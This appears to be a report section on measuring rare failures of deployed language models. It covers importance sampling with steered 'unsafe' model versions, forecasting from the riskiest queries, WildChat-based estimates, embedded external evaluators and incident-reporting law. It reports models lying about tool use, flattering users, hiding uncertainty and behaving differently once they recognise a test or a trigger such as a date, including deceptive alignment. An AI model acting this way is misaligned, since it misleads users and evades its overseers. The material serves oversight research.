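A developer can learn more from the same number of conversations by sampling those most likely to contain the failure. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and 90% of cases fall within the 1% of conversations that concern dangerous products. The failure rate within that 1% is 9 per million, so a sample of a million of those conversations would contain about nine cases. Multiplying that rate by 1% gives 0.9 per 10 million conversations overall, close to the true rate. Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of sampling to future simulations. It works only if the developer knows roughly where the failures occur, and it misses the 10% of cases that fall outside the sampled group.

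*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a program that learns which inputs a model is likely to fail on. For models that fail on 0.01–0.1% of benchmark questions, it estimated the failure rate with a standard error of about 1% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 observed failures to be that precise, which would take about 100 million questions at a failure rate of 0.01%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply weighting to the model's replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. They asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once, choosing the most probable word at every step. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random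 sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To avoid generating so many replies, the team made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations. They sampled k replies from the unsafe version and calculated

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(reply)/q(reply)] × h(reply)

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give to the reply, and h is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version half the time. If each harmful reply is 5,000 times more probable under the unsafe version, it counts as 1/5,000. With 250 harmful replies out of 500, the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. Had the developer sampled 500 replies from the original, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all.

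The method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for sycophancy, in a test that put 20 leading questions to each of two models. But it needs the model's weights, and its estimates depend on the judge. The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the original can give a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

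The method gives the risk for one wording of one question, and that risk can change greatly with the wording. The team had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The chance that Phi-4 would help with one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rose from one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

### Searching for rare inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures that depend on a rare input. Their models always chose the most probable next token, and the task was to estimate how often random inputs would produce a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

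Weighted sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects for having searched, was the most accurate method. Activation extrapolation was less accurate, though better than plain sampling, and it doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

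Wu and Hilton still see promise in estimating an output's probability without finding an input that produces it, because search can fail completely. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a value that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. A harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger would pose the same problem for search. But their experiments are far from a deployed assistant. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the target output was a single token, which a developer could simply block.

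Later work breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does for Wu and Hilton's problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used such a chain on commercial models, without access to their weights, to estimate how often a prompt sets off an extremely long response. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all above 878 tokens. They varied those prompts to make a new set of 1,000 that stayed above that length, and again kept the top tenth. After three such steps, about a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

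0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

The estimate took 3,700 responses, and plain sampling would have found about one case in that many. The prompts were random strings of tokens built with the help of a small second model. For some of the open-weight models in the study, changing that second model changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

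### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer can also forecast failures that no test has produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they expect

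−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

for large n, where C and k come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The developer would have good reason to worry even though every test response was harmless.

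The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models that are now several generations old. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes less compute than sampling and judging many responses.

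The forecasts depend on which ten queries happen to be riskiest. The team checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. It expects the method to extend to billions, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has confirmed that the trend stays linear that far. The method also assumes that future queries differ from the test queries only in number.

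### What a larger sample does not cure

That assumption matters for every method described here, because the failure rate depends on the users as well as the model:

overall failure rate = sum over situations of (share of conversations × failure rate in that situation)

Suppose 1 in every 100,000 conversations with the shop's assistant is about a swollen battery, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 of those. The overall rate is 1 in 10 million. Then a manufacturer recalls a popular pair of headphones, and 1 conversation in 100 is about swollen batteries. The rate rises a thousandfold to 1 in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed. Even a billion conversations sampled before the recall would have given a precise estimate of only the old rate. Williams and colleagues list seasonal habits, world events and new third-party tools among the things that can change usage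 like this. Sampling recent traffic helps only once the change has begun.

Some users deliberately try to make a model fail. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a forbidden answer, a person who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A customer who finds a phrase that makes the assistant promise refunds can post it on a forum, and by evening hundreds of people may be using it. Random sampling measures how often people come across a fault by accident, but it is a poor guide to how quickly someone searching for the fault will find it. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adjust their requests to the model's responses.

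A model may also behave well until it meets a condition that has not yet arisen. If it misbehaves only when the date is in 2027, no sample of conversations from 2026 will reveal the problem, however large. Extrapolation would not help, because the risk jumps at the trigger instead of growing steadily. Wu and Hilton discuss a worse version, known as deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues that it has left training and behaves well until it finds them. They suggest constructing a very broad distribution of artificial inputs, in which anything the model might meet after release has at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of catastrophe across it. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that no model could cause one by accident. This is a research proposal that developers could not carry out with present methods.

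For some harms, one case is too many. To be 95% confident that the next N conversations will contain at most ε cases on average, a developer needs a clean sample of

n = 3N/ε

If the developer will accept a 1 in 100 chance of a single disaster in a year, ε is 0.01 and n is 300 years of conversations. Sampling after release cannot provide this evidence, because the first case observed would already be a disaster. It is still useful for faults that a rollback or an apology can repair, but not for harms such as a leaked medical record or a customer following advice to puncture a battery.

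### How far stress tests fill the gap

Defenders of sampling can reply that nobody proposes using it alone. Williams and colleagues also recommend continued stress tests for rare and severe failures, in which testers deliberately create dangerous situations. This reply is strong when testers can specify the situation in advance. If the shop writes 300 different questions about swollen batteries, it has a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous advice at least once. It would need to read 30 million ordinary conversations to have the same chance. Testers can also set the clock to 2027, hire people to attack the assistant, and let an agent delete copies of files instead of the originals.

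Sampling can't rule out failures set off by a trigger nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Jones and colleagues add that a search for failures may find prompts so strange that no user would write them, or may look in the wrong place and miss the failure-causing prompts that users do write.

A stress test alone does not give the failure rate in ordinary use, but the shop can estimate that rate by combining the test results with its logs. If 3,000 battery questions produce 30 pieces of dangerous advice, and the logs show that 1 conversation in 100,000 is about swollen batteries, the shop can forecast one failure in 10 million conversations without having seen any in real use. When the recall begins, the shop can update the forecast the same day by counting how many customers are asking about batteries.

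## Evidence open to outsiders

The shop can combine its stress tests with its logs because it has both. A university that wanted to check ChatGPT in the same way could write 3,000 questions about swollen batteries, but it couldn't find out how often users ask them, because only OpenAI holds the conversations.

### One company samples, grades and reports

Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing conversations between users and AI models. Sheahan and Carroll note that AI companies usually cannot share these conversations with academics, safety organisations or one another. The best evidence about a model's behaviour therefore often stays with the company that built it.

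A published fault rate depends on the developer's choices about which conversations to sample, what counts as a fault, which grader to use and whether to publish at all. Even if each choice is reasonable, the result can mislead. Suppose an assistant makes 20 false promises in 80,000 consumer chats and 30 in 20,000 business chats, for a combined rate of 50 per 100,000. The developer leaves out the business chats because its contracts forbid reading them, which lowers the rate to 25. Its grader raises no false alarms but has a recall of only 60%, so the developer publishes a rate of 15. A reader who knows the recall can calculate the consumer rate of 25, but can't calculate the combined rate without data from the business chats.

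Real studies have similar gaps. OpenAI's replay study left out business customers, and an OpenAI model graded the replies of other OpenAI models. Outsiders also can't catch errors in the underlying counts. OpenAI found and disclosed that the study's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied, which is a good sign of honesty, but outsiders had no logs to check the figure against.

### A public collection of conversations

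The best-known public substitute is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their consent. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a code.

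People who accept such a deal are not typical users. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for help with writing or for creative writing, and only 7% were about coding. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. Most of the messages flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual, and that filter flagged about twice the share it did in a similar public collection from LMSYS, the group that launched Chatbot Arena. Free, anonymous access may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not type into their own accounts. People with a medical or legal worry had a reason to stay away, since they knew the team would publish what they wrote.

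The data are also old. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports very large, irregular spikes in its later traffic and uses only conversations from before September 2024. For that study, the larger release added only four months of more recent conversations.

Anyone can repeat an analysis of WildChat and change its assumptions. Potts and Sudhof, for example, excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing their sample of 100,000. A critic who thinks this hid some kinds of failure can put those conversations back and run the study again. OpenAI's figures leave out business chats, and nobody outside the company can add them back. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* shows a workable compromise. Its main data, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, cannot be released, so the study repeats its analyses on WildChat.

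### How well old public chats predict current faults

Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat to forecast a model's faults by deployment simulation. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies, and compared the fault rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. For a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns, an error of average size would give an estimate of about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, clearly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. An outsider who used them to judge whether a new release had improved would still be wrong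 more than a third of the time.

Some estimates were much less accurate than the average. In a related analysis that added two older models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one. They also report that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use, so testers can use old public chats to find at least one fault that did not exist when people wrote them.

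Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), so the loss of accuracy may be small, but it varies by fault. In Sheahan and Carroll's results, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, while the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed uncertainty.

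There are two reasons to doubt that the method works as well for models from companies other than OpenAI. First, WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models better. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. However, Petri uses artificial conversations, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches real use. Second, Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. A second grader gave nearly the same order, but it was OpenAI's o3, which could share the bias.

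The other doubt concerns agents, because nobody has shown that public chats can forecast what a coding agent will do over several hours. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6, because the average covers only eight faults, including those six. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy, since forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure. But the test used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far less agentic work than Codex, and about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages.

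Only OpenAI could calculate any of these errors, because the calculation required private data. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to publish the same check for their own models. Until those companies do, an outsider who tests Claude or Gemini on WildChat won't know the result's margin of error.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can also let outsiders work where the data are. In the past, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models on terms the developer set. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in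 development.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

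Two versions of a Reuters story differ on whether METR can see users' conversations. CNA's version, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, says customer data remain off limits. The shorter version, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions customer data only as something Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. If CNA's version is right, even the outsiders with the most access cannot check a fault rate against the conversations it was calculated from.

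OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists these agreements alongside two of Anthropic's. Some of its details come from the evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limit |
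|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
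| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitors | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Sees only what OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't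 look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's central point matches the terms the evaluators describe. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators.

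OpenAI has granted less than employee-like access. But fuller access on the same subjects would still leave ordinary use unchecked, because OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. None of the four evaluators is assigned to verify how often ChatGPT flatters or misleads the public. Transluce comes closest, since it could find that the tests OpenAI relies on miss deception or manipulation.

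Even with access, evaluators may not have time to read everything. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Outsiders who depend on automated graders need to measure the graders' recall and specificity, just as developers do.

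Payment can also bias an evaluation, because an evaluator that hopes to keep a large customer has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. METR's right to dispute redactions in public is a better safeguard than a promise of independence, because readers can see when METR uses it.

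### What the law makes developers report

These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can end them. Legally required reporting is less detailed, but developers can't opt out of it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025 it has required their providers to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

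California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The federal standards agency NIST worked on the monitoring of deployed systems in 2026, but because it is not a regulator, it can recommend what developers should measure but can't make them report it.

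These duties would reveal little about most of the faults that testing in use uncovers. California's definition centres on catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so it doesn't cover a model that flatters its users or invents refund policies. Under the EU's rules, such a model would have to be reported only if it led to serious harm. Incident reports also don't show how often a fault occurs. If one company files ten reports and another files two, the first may have a worse model, more users or better monitoring. The reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public-records law, so outsiders will see at most anonymised summaries.

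Lawsuits can make more evidence public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That number is an allegation, but a court can order a company to hand over evidence that no evaluator's contract covers.

### Checking without publishing the conversations

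Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing their names is not always enough to protect their privacy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed IP addresses and browser details in WildChat could let someone link one person's conversations. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, such as how much computing power it uses.

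Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the text of conversations, but a weak reason to withhold the grader's instructions, its recall, the sample size or the list of exclusions, since none of these identifies a user. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as one person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. For example, the details of a reward signal are valuable to competitors, but an outsider would also need them to trace a habit such as flattery to its cause. Showing them to a few evaluators who can publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, provided the evaluators can also say what they were not allowed to see.

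A developer could go further by letting outsiders count faults in conversations without reading them. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* describes a system for business customers with strict privacy requirements. Software analyses their content without giving OpenAI's staff access to it, then discards the data and keeps only narrow signals of abuse. OpenAI built the system to catch misuse by customers, but the same design could count a model's own faults. An outside evaluator would write the grader and set the sampling rule, and only the totals would leave the system. This could cover the business chats that current studies omit. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the grader on the full sample, unless its own staff could watch the run on site.
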